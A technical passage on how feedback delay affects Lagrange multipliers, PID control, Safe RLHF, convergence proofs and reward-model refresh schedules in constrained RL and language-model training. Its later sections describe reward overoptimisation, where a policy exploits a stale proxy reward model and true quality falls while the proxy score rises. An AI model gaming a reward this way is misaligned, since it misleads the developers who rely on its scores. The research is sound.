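In each round of training, 104 copies of the robot took 128 steps each. The code then changed λ once and updated the policy eight times. The cost reading came from episodes that had just ended. A 1,000-step episode takes almost eight rounds, so its average step was about four rounds old. This created an unintended lag of roughly 30 policy updates.

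With the ordinary rule, the cost oscillated, or overshot and settled slowly, in most of the tasks. Stooke and colleagues varied the integral gain K_I, which plays the role of α, over several orders of magnitude. As K_I rose, the cost swings became smaller and quicker and finally disappeared, but at high values the robots also earned less reward.

They then added a proportional term with a gain of 0.25 or 1. On DoggoGoal2, this reduced most of the oscillations to the noise level at any K_I above 0.0001, while the reward stayed fairly high at any K_I below 0.1. On DoggoButton1 with K_I at 0.01, a proportional gain of 1 damped the oscillations at each of four limits, from 50 to 200.

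To compare settings, they summed the excess cost over each run and averaged the totals over four runs. Proportional control lowered this total on all four tasks over a wide range of K_I. When K_I was above 0.1, the integral term dominated and the benefit disappeared. For DoggoGoal2 they also plotted the total against the final reward, and proportional control reached combinations of high reward and low violation that no setting of the ordinary rule did.

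The oscillator equation explains the improvement. A proportional term raises λ while the cost is rising and lowers λ while the cost is falling, so it opposes changes in the cost as friction opposes motion. In the one-variable model, adding a proportional term with gain κ replaces a with a + κ when readings arrive without delay.

When readings are late, the damping from the proportional term is late too, so raising the proportional gain increases the delay margin only up to a point. With a = 0.1 and α = 1, a proportional gain of 1 raises the margin from 0.10 to 0.77. With a = 1 and α = 1, the same gain raises it from 1.15 to 1.57, but a gain of 4 lowers it to 0.45. A developer who raises the proportional gain to stop an oscillation could therefore leave the run less tolerant of delay than before.

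The derivative term removed overshoot under both the ordinary rule and the proportional version, and it also slowed the cost's approach to the limit. In two other tests, Stooke and colleagues raised the limit partway through training, from 10 to 35 on PointGoal1 and from 50 to 100 on CarButton1. With the derivative term, the cost climbed to the new limit more gradually and overshot it less. In the spring picture, the term makes the weight heavier, so it moves more slowly. Stooke and colleagues caution that the derivative term may be prone to instability.

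The added proportional and derivative terms both need smoothing because cost readings are noisy. The proportional term used a moving average with a factor of 0.95, which gives its readings a mean age of about 19 rounds. The derivative term used a factor of 0.9 and compared costs 15 rounds apart. The terms still worked even though these lags are longer than the four-round lag from the episodes, so the swings they damped must have been slow compared with the lags.

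The right gain also depends on the size of the reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 had the same effect as dividing all the controller's gains by 10. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost's share of each policy update to match the reward's, and training was then almost identical across a hundredfold range of reward sizes. Without such a correction, the balance between reward and cost can shift as a policy learns, which also changes the delay margin.

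Later results with PID control were more mixed. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) agrees that λ oscillates because it lags behind rapid changes in the policy's behaviour. But it studies networks that set a separate λ for each state, and for these PID control often did no better than the ordinary rule. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats PID and the ordinary rule as special cases of a broader controller. In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) compared ways of updating λ on eight tasks and found that the results were highly sensitive to the value of λ.

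### Why did a faster multiplier reduce the swings?

Stooke and colleagues' sweep of K_I seems to contradict the theory. According to the table of delay margins, a high gain causes overshoot and leaves little margin for delay, but in the sweep the cost oscillations shrank as the gain rose.

Part of the answer is that overshoot measures a swing relative to the change that caused it, while the experiments measured the swing's actual size. Suppose that a = 1, that readings are prompt, and that a run starts exactly at the cost limit with λ one unit too low. A fast multiplier makes up the shortfall before the cost has risen far. It then goes further past the value it needs:

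| Gain α | Highest excess cost | Overshoot of λ | Delay margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.74 | none | 5.5 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 16% | 1.15 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 44% | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 85% | 0.01 |

As the gain rises, the cost swings get smaller and quicker, as they did in Safety Gym, but λ becomes unstable instead. Stooke and colleagues saw this in DoggoButton1 with K_I at 0.1, where the cost was steady but the penalty's share of the training signal jumped between its extremes during the first 500 rounds. They blame these jumps for the lost reward. The robot can learn something about earning reward in every round when λ is steady, but when λ jumps, it spends some rounds learning almost nothing except how to avoid hazards.

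*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case. If the code holds the policy fixed and solves exactly for λ, it sets λ to the maximum permitted value when the cost is above the limit and to zero when the cost is below it. Engineers call this bang-bang control. A simple thermostat works the same way, switching the heating fully on or fully off. The room stays at a fairly even temperature because it warms and cools slowly compared with the switching.

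Stooke and colleagues' software also limits the harm from an extreme λ. It divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, so the penalty's weight, λ/(1 + λ), never exceeds 1. A very large λ can therefore turn a policy update almost entirely towards safety, but it can't make the update enormous.

None of this protects a fast multiplier from late readings. Suppose the cost can rise or fall by up to 2 per round and the penalty is either on or off. If the penalty switches four rounds late, the cost runs 8 past the limit before it turns back, and the full cycle takes 16 rounds. Noise could easily hide a swing of that size when the limit is 200. If the penalty switches 40 rounds late, the cost runs 80 past the limit, and the cycle takes 160 rounds.

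The experiments and the theory are compatible because Stooke and colleagues varied the gain at a single, fairly short lag and didn't test whether the fast multiplier would still control the cost at a longer one. The model predicts that the fast multiplier would be the first to fail as the lag grows. Proofs that the ordinary method converges commonly assume the opposite, that λ changes more slowly than the policy. A slow λ can allow many violations before the penalty takes full effect.

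### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) applied the Lagrange multiplier to language models. In ordinary RLHF, people choose which of two answers they prefer overall, so they have to weigh helpfulness against harm themselves. The Peking University team instead had workers mark each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, then rank the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

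The team trained two models from these judgements. The reward model scores helpfulness, and the cost model scores harm. The cost model is trained to score unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below, which makes zero a meaningful limit. The policy then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a threshold, which was 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the other two.

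The appendix gives the rule for λ:

ln(new λ) = ln λ + α · λ · J

J is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the threshold. The code estimates J from a moving average of the cost model's scores, which adds a lag. The paper's list of settings doesn't include the length of the moving average. λ started at 1, 0.5 and 1 in the three rounds, and α was 0.01, 0.04 and 0.04.

The logarithm keeps λ above zero, but it also makes the gain depend on λ. For small steps, λ changes by about α · λ² · J per update. If α is 0.01 and the average cost stays 2 above the threshold, λ takes about 40 updates to rise from 1 to 5, but about 450 to rise from 0.1 to 1. The published curves for the first round cover only about 300 steps. The rule would therefore respond slowly to a new kind of harm after a long stretch of safe answers, because λ would be small. When λ is already large, the rule responds quickly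 and the loop has its smallest delay margin.

The code also divides the objective by 1 + λ, as Stooke and colleagues' code does, and applies the KL penalty to both the reward and the cost. Together, these steps keep the penalty's weight at 0.1 for any λ, so any damping it provides does not vanish as λ rises.

To test whether adapting λ helped, Dai and colleagues trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost (0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100) and compared each model's answers with those of the starting model, Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but improved the model less than Safe RLHF did. In the adaptive run, λ fell once the model met the threshold, which left more room to improve helpfulness.

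After three rounds, human raters judged 2.45% of answers to the team's test questions harmful, down from 53.08%, and also found the answers more helpful. The drop reflects new data and new attack prompts as well as the multiplier.

The comparison with fixed weights is good evidence for adjusting the penalty but little evidence about the effect of lag, because Dai and colleagues did not vary the delay. For every method, they also tested models from different points in the run and picked one that was well trained but not over-optimised. Choosing a model this way can avoid the worst part of an oscillation, but it does not help a developer who has to use the final model or needs the model to behave safely throughout training.

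### Multipliers in later language models

Later papers report some multipliers that behaved as intended, mostly in short runs. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) also trained a version of Alpaca-7B. λ rose while the cost was above the threshold and fell once the cost was below it. The results were identical with upper limits on λ of 5, 10 and 20, so λ probably never reached 5. But the adaptive stage started from a model already trained with λ at 2 and lasted only 20 steps. λ rose and fell only once in that time, which is too little to show whether the swings would have died out.

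*RedRFT* (2025) reports that a badly chosen learning rate for λ makes λ oscillate severely and destabilises language model fine-tuning. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes a modified update that makes the final policy, not just an average over the run, approach the solution.

A limit on λ can cause lag, depending on how the code applies it. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tested an earlier method that keeps λ between −1 and 1 by passing an internal value through the tanh function, which flattens out at both ends. λ stayed high for too long after the model met its constraint. If the internal value has climbed to 3, for example, λ is 0.995, and the internal value has to fall to 0.55 before λ drops to 0.5. The same kind of windup affected β at the start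 of OpenAI's runs. The paper replaced tanh with a cut-off at −1 and 1, which lets λ start falling as soon as the error changes sign.

The choice of optimiser can also change what a given λ does. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) studies GRPO, which divides each answer's relative score by the spread of the scores for that prompt. If the code combines the reward and the penalties into one score before dividing, they share one divisor. Raising λ for one rule then increases the spread, which weakens the effect of the reward and of every other rule.

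Violations also have less influence as they become rarer. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no violation score is 0.5 when half of the answers break the rule, but 0.14 when 2% do. At the same λ, the rule's weight relative to the reward, with each measured in standard deviations, falls to about a quarter of what it was. The controller's effective gain therefore changes during training even if α stays fixed. Girgis and colleagues avoid this by dividing the reward and each penalty by its own standard deviation before combining them. They tested this method on a grid world with lava and a battery to keep charged, a driving benchmark and a set of maths problems. It satisfied the constraints better than the alternatives and matched or beat them on the tasks themselves.

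Rajput and Vogelstein (2026), in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model with a limit on how many clarifying questions it asks, to protect users' time rather than safety. Before training, the model asked 0.856 questions per problem. With a limit of 0.5, one trained model asked 0.453 without a significant change in accuracy. When the limit was tight, λ rose early and then settled. At a limit of 1.0, λ was positive only some of the time, and at higher limits it stayed near zero because the model was already within the limit.

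Rajput and Vogelstein's code changed λ after each batch and before updating the policy, so the readings were prompt, but they were noisy because each batch contained only 32 conversations. If the number of questions varied between conversations with a standard deviation of 0.7, the average for a batch would typically be off by 0.12, a quarter of the tightest limit that didn't hurt accuracy. Rajput and Vogelstein say that small batches destabilised λ and probably contributed to the differences between runs with the same settings. Their runs lasted only 80 rounds, and they leave open whether λ would stay stable in larger models.

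## What can be proved about constraint violations under delayed feedback?

An experiment shows how λ behaved at one lag in one setting. A proof can cover every lag up to a stated limit, but only for problems that meet its assumptions. Most of the relevant proofs treat constrained training as a contest over a single function:

f = −reward + λ · (cost − limit)

Training adjusts the policy to decrease f and λ to increase it. The solution is a saddle point, where changing the policy alone cannot decrease f and changing λ alone cannot increase it.

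For the drone, f is −4 + 1.2 · x · y, where x is the probability of flying minus 0.5 and y is λ minus 2. Apart from the constants, which make no real difference, this is the field's standard example, f(x, y) = xy, which has its saddle point at x = y = 0.

### A spiral in the simplest example

With a step size of α, the plain method updates both variables from their old values:

new x = x − α · y

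new y = y + α · x

Squaring both lines and adding them shows that x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + α² at every step, so the distance from the saddle point grows by a factor of √(1 + α²), whatever the value of α. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) proves this and also considers taking turns, so that y responds to the new x. The point then circles the solution without reaching it or escaping. Compared with taking turns, the plain method updates λ using a reading that is one update old, the same delay at which the drone's swings grew by 13% per cycle.

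Extra-gradient, an older method, takes a trial step, measures the slopes there, then returns to where it started and takes the real step with those slopes. Gidel and colleagues show that each real step multiplies x² + y² by 1 − α² + α⁴, so the point converges for any step size α below 1.

The method needs fresh slopes, however. Adibi, Mitra and Hassani (2023), in *Min-Max Optimization under Delays*, ran it on the same example with α = 0.2 and slopes that were one step old, the shortest possible delay. It diverged. Solving the equations gives these rates:

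| Method, with α = 0.2 | Distance multiplied at each step by | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, fresh slopes | 1.020 | doubles every 35 steps |
| Extra-gradient, fresh slopes | 0.981 | halves every 35 steps |
| Extra-gradient, slopes one step old | 1.025 | doubles every 28 steps |

For small steps, the distance changes by a factor of about 1 + lag · α², with the lag counted in steps. The plain method lags by half a step, as step-by-step updates usually do. Looking one step ahead turns this into a half-step lead, and a one-step delay turns it back into a half-step lag. A smaller α slows the spiral but doesn't reverse it.

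Delay does much less harm in ordinary minimisation. *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier for Large-Scale Asynchronous Pipeline Parallel* (2026) analyses language model pretraining, where the optimiser minimises a single loss, and finds that a one-step delay generally adds only a small term to the error bound. Even if training works well with slightly old gradients, a developer can't assume that it still will with a multiplier added.

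### Conditions that restore convergence

Adibi and colleagues prove that both methods converge despite delays if the slopes have an upper limit and do not change too abruptly. For extra-gradient, x and y must also stay within a bounded region. The proofs measure error by how much the two sides could still gain by changing alone, and the bound on this error is proportional to

√(maximum delay / number of steps)

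Raising the maximum delay from 2 to 8 therefore requires four times as many steps for the same guarantee. Even a short delay slows extra-gradient. With fresh slopes, taking four times as many steps cuts the error bound to a quarter, but with late slopes it only halves the bound. Adibi and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could close this gap.

The example f = xy breaks the first condition, because its slopes grow without limit as x and y grow. Capping λ would solve this for the drone, since the probability of flying already has to lie between 0 and 1. But the guarantee applies to the average of all the points visited, not to the last one, so a drone that kept swinging evenly around the solution would still satisfy it.

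Adibi and colleagues prove a stronger result for the case where f curves upwards in x and downwards in y everywhere, by at least some fixed amount. The plain method's latest point then approaches the solution at an exponential rate, even with no limit on the slopes. The time this takes grows with the cube of the maximum delay. The constants in the proof are very conservative. Even in the most favourable case, halving the guaranteed bound on the distance to the solution takes about 12,800 steps at a delay of 1 and 818,000 at a delay of 4. By comparison, the OpenAI runs that Ziegler and colleagues described contained at most about 16,000 updates.

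An ordinary Lagrange multiplier doesn't meet the curvature condition, because f is linear in λ. Subtracting a small multiple of λ² would add curvature but also move the solution. λ would then stay positive only while the cost stayed slightly above the limit. Stooke and colleagues kept their integral term to avoid this kind of small, persistent violation.

### A proof for language model alignment

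*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* gets round the missing curvature in λ with a method related to extra-gradient. It keeps a predicted and an actual version of both the policy and λ, and each update has four parts:

1. Predict the next policy, using the λ predicted in the previous update.
2. Predict the next λ, using the cost of the policy predicted in the previous update.
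3. Return to the actual policy and update it with the newly predicted λ.
4. Return to the actual λ and update it with the cost of the newly predicted policy.

The theorem bounds the sum of the KL divergence between the best policy and the actual one and the squared error in λ, and this bound shrinks by a constant factor with every update. The guarantee therefore covers the final policy, which is the one a developer would release. It assumes that rewards are bounded, the reference policy gives every answer at least some minimum probability, and some policy meets every constraint with a margin (Slater's condition). It also relies on a KL penalty, which gives the objective curvature with respect to the policy.

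The theorem assumes feedback arrives without delay. The last part of each update uses the exact average cost of a policy predicted moments earlier. A second version, for neural networks, guarantees only that the policy ends up near the solution. It allows for errors in the policy's updates but still assumes the readings for λ are exact, so neither version covers late cost readings.

The paper's toy problem shows how much a single update of delay can matter. A policy chooses between two answers, one of which earns more reward but breaks a rule, and the constraint limits that answer to a probability of 30%. The KL penalty coefficient β is 0.05, and both step sizes are 0.6. The ordinary method failed to settle, while the optimistic one converged. In a linear approximation near the solution, the ordinary method's swings grow by about 2% per update if λ uses the policy from before the update,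 and shrink by about 1.5% if it uses the policy from after it. With steps this large, the KL penalty damps the swings too weakly to offset even one update of lag.

The paper also tested a simplified version on the Alpaca model from Safe RLHF, with step sizes chosen to make the ordinary method unstable. This version updates λ using twice the latest violation minus the previous one. It met the safety constraint and achieved competitive reward, while the ordinary method ended up less safe. Because these updates accumulate in λ, this amounts to adding a proportional term to the ordinary rule, much as Stooke and colleagues did. The test did not vary the delay.

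Results from game theory suggest that learning rules can compensate for delay by extrapolating far enough ahead. *Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction* (2025) simulated two players learning a weighted version of rock-paper-scissors from results four rounds old. The learning rule extrapolates by giving extra weight to the latest available result. The players spiralled away from the solution with weights of 3 and 4 but converged with weights of 5 and 6. This fits the half-step rule above, in which each unit of weight cancels one step of lag and a delay of four steps needs a weight above 4.5.

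*Linear Convergence in Games with Delayed Feedback via Extra Prediction* (Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu, 2026) proves convergence at any fixed delay for games of the same form as f = xy, provided the steps are small enough. Raising the delay from 2 to 8 rounds multiplies the guaranteed settling time by 243 with the shortest look-ahead that works, and by about 12 with a longer one. The proof assumes that players receive exact feedback and can choose any number, positive or negative. It therefore doesn't cover noisy feedback or a λ that can't fall below zero, and a proof for constrained language model training with delay would have to cover both.

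### Adding up violations over a run

Another branch of theory studies how much harm a learner does while it is learning. In online convex optimisation, a learner makes one decision in each of T rounds. Each decision brings a loss and a constraint value, which is positive if the decision broke the constraint. The loss and constraint functions can change every round, and with a delay of τ the learner sees them τ rounds late. In a training run, a round would be a policy update and the constraint value would be the cost minus the limit.

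Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single decision, chosen with hindsight, that satisfies every round's constraint. Cumulative violation is the sum of the constraint values over all rounds. Researchers look for bounds on both totals that grow more slowly than the number of rounds, T, because the average per round then shrinks towards zero.

Cao, Zhang and Poor (2021), in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization With Feedback Delays*, proved such bounds for a modified saddle-point method. They also covered learners who see only the values of the functions at two points near each decision. Liu, Xiao and Zhang (2022), in *Augmented Lagrangian Methods for Time-varying Constrained Online Convex Optimization*, give the earlier bounds as √(τT) for regret and T^(3/4) · τ^(1/4) for violation. Their own method has the same regret bound and a violation bound of T^(1/2) · τ^(3/2).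 For 10,000 rounds, these expressions give:

| Delay τ (rounds) | Regret, both methods | Violation, Cao and colleagues | Violation, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 4 | 200 | 1,414 | 800 |
| 8 | 283 | 1,682 | 2,263 |
| 16 | 400 | 2,000 | 6,400 |

The newer bound is lower only while the delay is below T^(1/5), or about six rounds here. Asynchronous training systems commonly allow lags of 4 to 8 versions. The figures leave out constants, so they show how the bounds grow, not how many violations to expect. Liu and colleagues' constants rise steeply if even the safest decision only narrowly meets the constraint.

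Some of this growth is unavoidable. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) considers learners with no long-term constraint. Their best possible regret grows as √T plus the square root of the total delay. A delay of 8 in each of 10,000 rounds gives a total of 80,000, with a square root of 283. If one of those results instead took 5,000 rounds to arrive, the square root would rise only to 292. A few very late results therefore raise this regret only slightly, whereas bounds based on the maximum delay treat every result as if it were as late as the latest one.

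Curvature helps here too. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the constrained online convex optimization with feedback delay* that if every loss function has a minimum amount of curvature, both regret and violation grow no faster than the delay times the logarithm of T. For a delay of 4 and 10,000 rounds, that product is about 37.

### What a small total can hide

Liu and colleagues define cumulative violation so that slack in one round can cancel a violation in another. *Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) notes that a slowly growing total therefore means only that the constraints hold on average. The first row below uses the drone, which exceeds its cost limit by 0.6 when it always flies and stays 0.6 under it when it always hovers. The other rows describe systems with the same number of rounds.

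| Behaviour over 10,000 rounds | Total with slack cancelling | Total of violations alone | Worst round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flies for 5,000 rounds, then hovers for 5,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 0.6 |
| Goes 0.01 over the limit in every round | 100 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Goes 50 over the limit once, then stays 0.01 under it | −50 | 50 | 50 |

The drone breaks its limit for half the run but gets a perfect total, while the system that is barely over the limit gets the worst total. An oscillating multiplier can produce a total close to zero in the same way as the drone.

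*Dynamic Optimistic Constrained OCO with Memory via Delay Equivalence* (Abdullah, Elayoubi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same stricter measure as Huang and colleagues, counting only the violations and ignoring the slack. Its method can use predictions of feedback that hasn't arrived, and it compares the learner with a series of decisions that may change over time. That comparison suits training, where the best response changes as the policy learns. If the learner knows in advance how much the series will move, the main term in the violation bound grows with (delay + 1)^(3/2), so a delay of 8 makes it 27 times as large as it would be with no delay. The bound shrinks as the predictions improve.

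The stricter measure counts the drone's violations, but it still rates the system with one violation of 50 as better than the one that exceeds the constraint by 0.01 in every round. If a single severe violation is unacceptable, the developer needs a limit on the worst round, which neither total provides.

### Controlling risk with late feedback

A simpler kind of controller has a guarantee that needs no convexity at all. In online conformal risk control, a model returns a set of possible answers instead of one. Every candidate has a score between 0 and B, with higher scores for worse candidates, and the set contains all those that score no more than a threshold r. The loss might be 1 if the correct answer is missing from the set and 0 otherwise. When the loss from an earlier round arrives, the code updates the threshold:

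new r = r + η · (loss − target)

This is the ordinary rule for λ with a different quantity to adjust. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, show that after T rounds the average loss differs from the target by at most

B / (ηT) + (maximum delay + 1) / T

If B is 1, η is 0.05 and the maximum delay is 70 rounds, the bound after 10,000 rounds is 0.009. A system with a target of 10% would therefore end up between 9.1% and 10.9%, whatever questions it received.

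The reason is that r is bounded. Once r reaches B, the set contains every answer and each new loss is zero, so only earlier losses that haven't arrived yet can push r higher. Below zero, the set is empty and every new loss is 1, so only those earlier losses can push r lower. Since r records the sum of all past errors, bounding r also bounds that sum.

This guarantee also bounds only an average. If the correct answers suddenly began to score close to 1 while r was near zero, the system above could fail about 90 times in a row, because feedback on the first failures would take 70 rounds to arrive and r would then need more than 20 rounds to rise. A larger η tightens the bound but also makes r swing further in response to late losses.

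Wang and Simeone's main contribution concerns feedback that never arrives. People checking the answers may be able to keep only K cases open at once. Their system chooses at random which cases to follow and gives the results more weight to make up for the missing ones. The error shrinks as (maximum delay / T)^(K/(K+1)). In the example, leaving out constants, this is 0.084 with one open case and 0.019 with four, compared with 0.007 when people follow every case. Roughly ln(T / maximum delay) open cases, or about five here, are enough to match the rate for following every case, up to a constant factor.

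### Which assumptions fail for neural networks?

Convexity is the assumption that most obviously fails. Average reward and average cost are linear in the probabilities that a policy gives to its answers, so the theorems on convex problems could apply to a policy stored as a table of probabilities. They don't apply to the weights of a neural network, because the probabilities depend nonlinearly on the weights and the problem is generally no longer convex. This also undermines guarantees about averages, because a model made by averaging the weights from different points in a run wouldn't necessarily behave like the average of the models at those points.

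Most of the online results also assume richer feedback than training provides. Liu and colleagues' learner eventually receives the whole constraint function, which gives the cost of every decision it could have made. A training run provides only a noisy average cost for the answers the policy wrote. Cao and colleagues' two-point version is closer to training conditions, but it needs cost measurements at two chosen points around each decision.

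Another problem is that the proofs typically require step sizes below a limit that depends on L, the maximum rate at which the gradient changes. Nobody knows L for a large network, and it can shift during training. *GAC* includes a convergence analysis for GRPO with stale answers, which treats staleness as a bias added to the true gradient. The analysis assumes a step size of at most 1/(4L) and noise that has limited variance and averages to zero. It covers a single objective with no multiplier. Adibi and colleagues' proofs concern plain gradient steps, but real runs tend to use Adam, which rescales each step.

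Other assumptions are easier to meet. A developer can cap λ and the size of each gradient. Slater's condition is plausible when a very cautious policy would satisfy the limit comfortably, though not when several strict limits conflict. Asynchronous systems often enforce a maximum delay, but the delay has no maximum when a person has to notice the fault.

Conformal risk control avoids most of these problems because it treats the model as a black box. But it needs a setting that brings the loss to zero in the next round. The parameter r has one because it acts directly on the output, and a filter that withholds risky answers could have one too. λ has no such setting because the policy responds to it only gradually.

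## What happens between refreshes of a reward model?

The proofs above allow late feedback but assume that it correctly describes the decision it belongs to. A frozen reward model breaks that assumption because its scores, though immediate, become less accurate as the policy changes. It can repeat the same mistake at every update until the developer retrains it.

The refresh interval is the number of policy updates between retrainings of the reward model. The reward model is on average half an interval stale, or 500 updates for an interval of 1,000. The resulting damage is harder to predict, because it depends on how far the policy has moved since the last retraining and on what the reward model gets wrong about the outputs the policy now produces.

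### Why the scores go wrong

Suppose the ideal answer to a prompt is 200 words long, and quality falls with the square of the distance from that length. The reference policy writes answers of 50 to 150 words. Longer answers are always better in this range, so a reward model that fits a straight line to people's judgements learns to add points for every extra word. The policy lengthens its answers in response. Answers of 300 words are no better than answers of 100, since both are 100 words from the ideal, but the reward model gives the 300-word answers its highest scores yet.

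Collecting more judgements of short answers would not help, because the best straight line through them would still slope upwards. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that this is a general problem. If a reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, its best fit depends on which answers it learns from. After the first policy update, the best fit for the reference policy's answers is generally no longer the best fit for the current policy's, even with unlimited labels for the old answers.

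*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) separates this problem from ordinary noise. Suppose that an answer's true quality and the reward model's error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. An answer's true quality is then, on average, only half as far above the mean as its score. This noise exaggerates the policy's progress, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. By contrast, quality falls at 300 words because length stops tracking quality outside the range of the training data. Gao and colleagues think failures like this are the main cause when more training makes a policy worse.

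A controller can't correct the problem because its readings show no error. The proxy reward keeps rising, which looks like success. An adaptive KL penalty responds to how far the policy has drifted, whether the drift helps or harms. A Lagrange multiplier λ can make things worse. If a stale cost model misses a new kind of harm, the measured cost stays below the limit, and the algorithm lowers λ while the real cost rises.

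### How far can a policy drift before quality falls?

Gao and colleagues measured this at OpenAI with a reward model in place of people. It had 6 billion parameters, and its score was the gold reward. It judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these judgements to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, whose scores were the proxy reward. They then trained a policy on the proxy reward, without a KL penalty, and tracked both scores. The gold reward rose and then fell along a curve that they fitted with

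gold reward = d · (α − β · log d)

where d is the square root of the KL from the reference policy and the logarithm is natural. The reference policy itself has a gold reward of zero. Here α and β are constants fitted to the measurements. This β is not the penalty coefficient, and this α is not the gain of a multiplier.

The curve's slope is α − β · log d − β. Setting this to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so the gold reward peaks at

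d = exp(α/β − 1)

The gold reward at the peak is β times this distance. It falls back to zero when log d = α/β, where d is 2.72 times as large as at the peak and KL is 7.4 times as large.

This example uses the illustrative values α = 0.3 and β = 0.1. In the runs without a penalty, KL grew roughly quadratically with training steps, so d grew roughly linearly. The last column assumes that d grows by 0.01 per policy update.

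| d | KL (nats) | Gold reward | Policy update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.46 | 200 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.70 | 500 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0.74 (peak) | 740 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.70 | 1,000 |
| 15 | 225 | 0.44 | 1,500 |
| 20.1 | 403 | 0 | 2,010 |

The peak's position is very sensitive to the constants. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.08 moves the peak from 55 nats to 245. Gao and colleagues found that β fell steadily as the reward model grew, while α hardly changed, so a policy could drift further before a larger reward model failed. Policy size mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its best gold reward at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion.

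The paper's numbers are out of date because it used GPT-3 models and reward models that are small by current standards. Its method has lasted better, and the 2025 experiments described below also use a large reward model in place of people.

### Refreshing before and after the peak

Gao and colleagues also predicted the effect of refreshes, assuming that each new reward model has the same α and β as the last and that distances are additive. Under these assumptions, a refresh puts the policy at the start of a new curve, and the policy keeps the gold reward it has already gained.

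With the constants above, a first refresh at update 500 comes before any harm, because the gold reward is 0.70 and still rising. If the first refresh comes at update 1,500 instead, the gold reward has already peaked at 0.74 and fallen to 0.44, and the policy has been getting worse for half the interval. After another 500 updates on the new reward model, the gold reward reaches 1.39 at update 1,000 in the first case, but only 1.13 at update 2,000 in the second.

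If a developer uses k reward models in turn, each for an equal share of the distance d, the formula adds β · d · log k to the final gold reward. Over 1,500 updates, the final gold reward is 2.09 with three reward models and 0.44 with one.

Refreshing the reward model earlier is better than waiting until just before the peak, because the gold reward rises fastest soon after a refresh. The formula therefore always favours a shorter interval. Gao and colleagues warn that this can't hold for arbitrarily short intervals, because the curve is unrealistic at very short distances, where its slope becomes infinite.

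The supply of labels also limits how much refreshing can help. In their experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and repeating the same comparisons four times did not help. A developer who split 20,000 labels among 20 refreshes, using each label only once, would have 1,000 per refresh and get 20 nearly useless reward models. Refreshing also doesn't change α, the term in the formula that captures the effect of ordinary noise.

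The assumption that a policy keeps its gains also means it can recover from its losses. Under this assumption, a policy that has gone far past the peak starts its next curve just as steeply as one that hasn't, but later experiments contradict this.

### A KL penalty as early stopping

In a separate set of runs, Gao and colleagues added KL penalties of different strengths. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had drifted. A stronger penalty made the policy stop sooner on the same curve, so it affected the gold reward much as stopping training early would. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but did not measurably raise the gold reward. The researchers caution that the result may depend heavily on their training settings.

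If it holds, accurate KL control is useful only when the target is near the peak in gold reward. In the example, a target of 25 nats would hold the policy at a gold reward of 0.70, and a target of 225 would hold it at 0.44. The controller's error would be zero in both cases. To locate the peak, the developer needs fresh judgements of the policy's answers, which a refresh also needs.

### Retraining during the run

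Ziegler and colleagues tied their refreshes to the supply of human labels. Before the policy wrote its nth answer, the code waited for this many labels:

N₀ + (N − N₀) · (1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

Here N₀ is the number collected before training, N is the final number, and 2,000,000 is the total number of answers in the run. To keep labellers busy, the software requested labels well before they were needed and kept at least 1,000 unanswered questions in reserve.

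The code trained the reward model once at the start and 19 more times at equal steps in the number of labels. Under the formula, labels were collected fastest at the beginning, so the early refreshes came close together. If the 19 refreshes divided the new labels into 20 equal parts, the first came after about 51,000 answers, and the last reward model was used for the final 447,000. On the summarisation tasks, the refresh interval would have grown from about 400 policy updates to about 3,500. Each retraining started from the original language model and went once through all the labels collected so far, so the old labels stayed in use.

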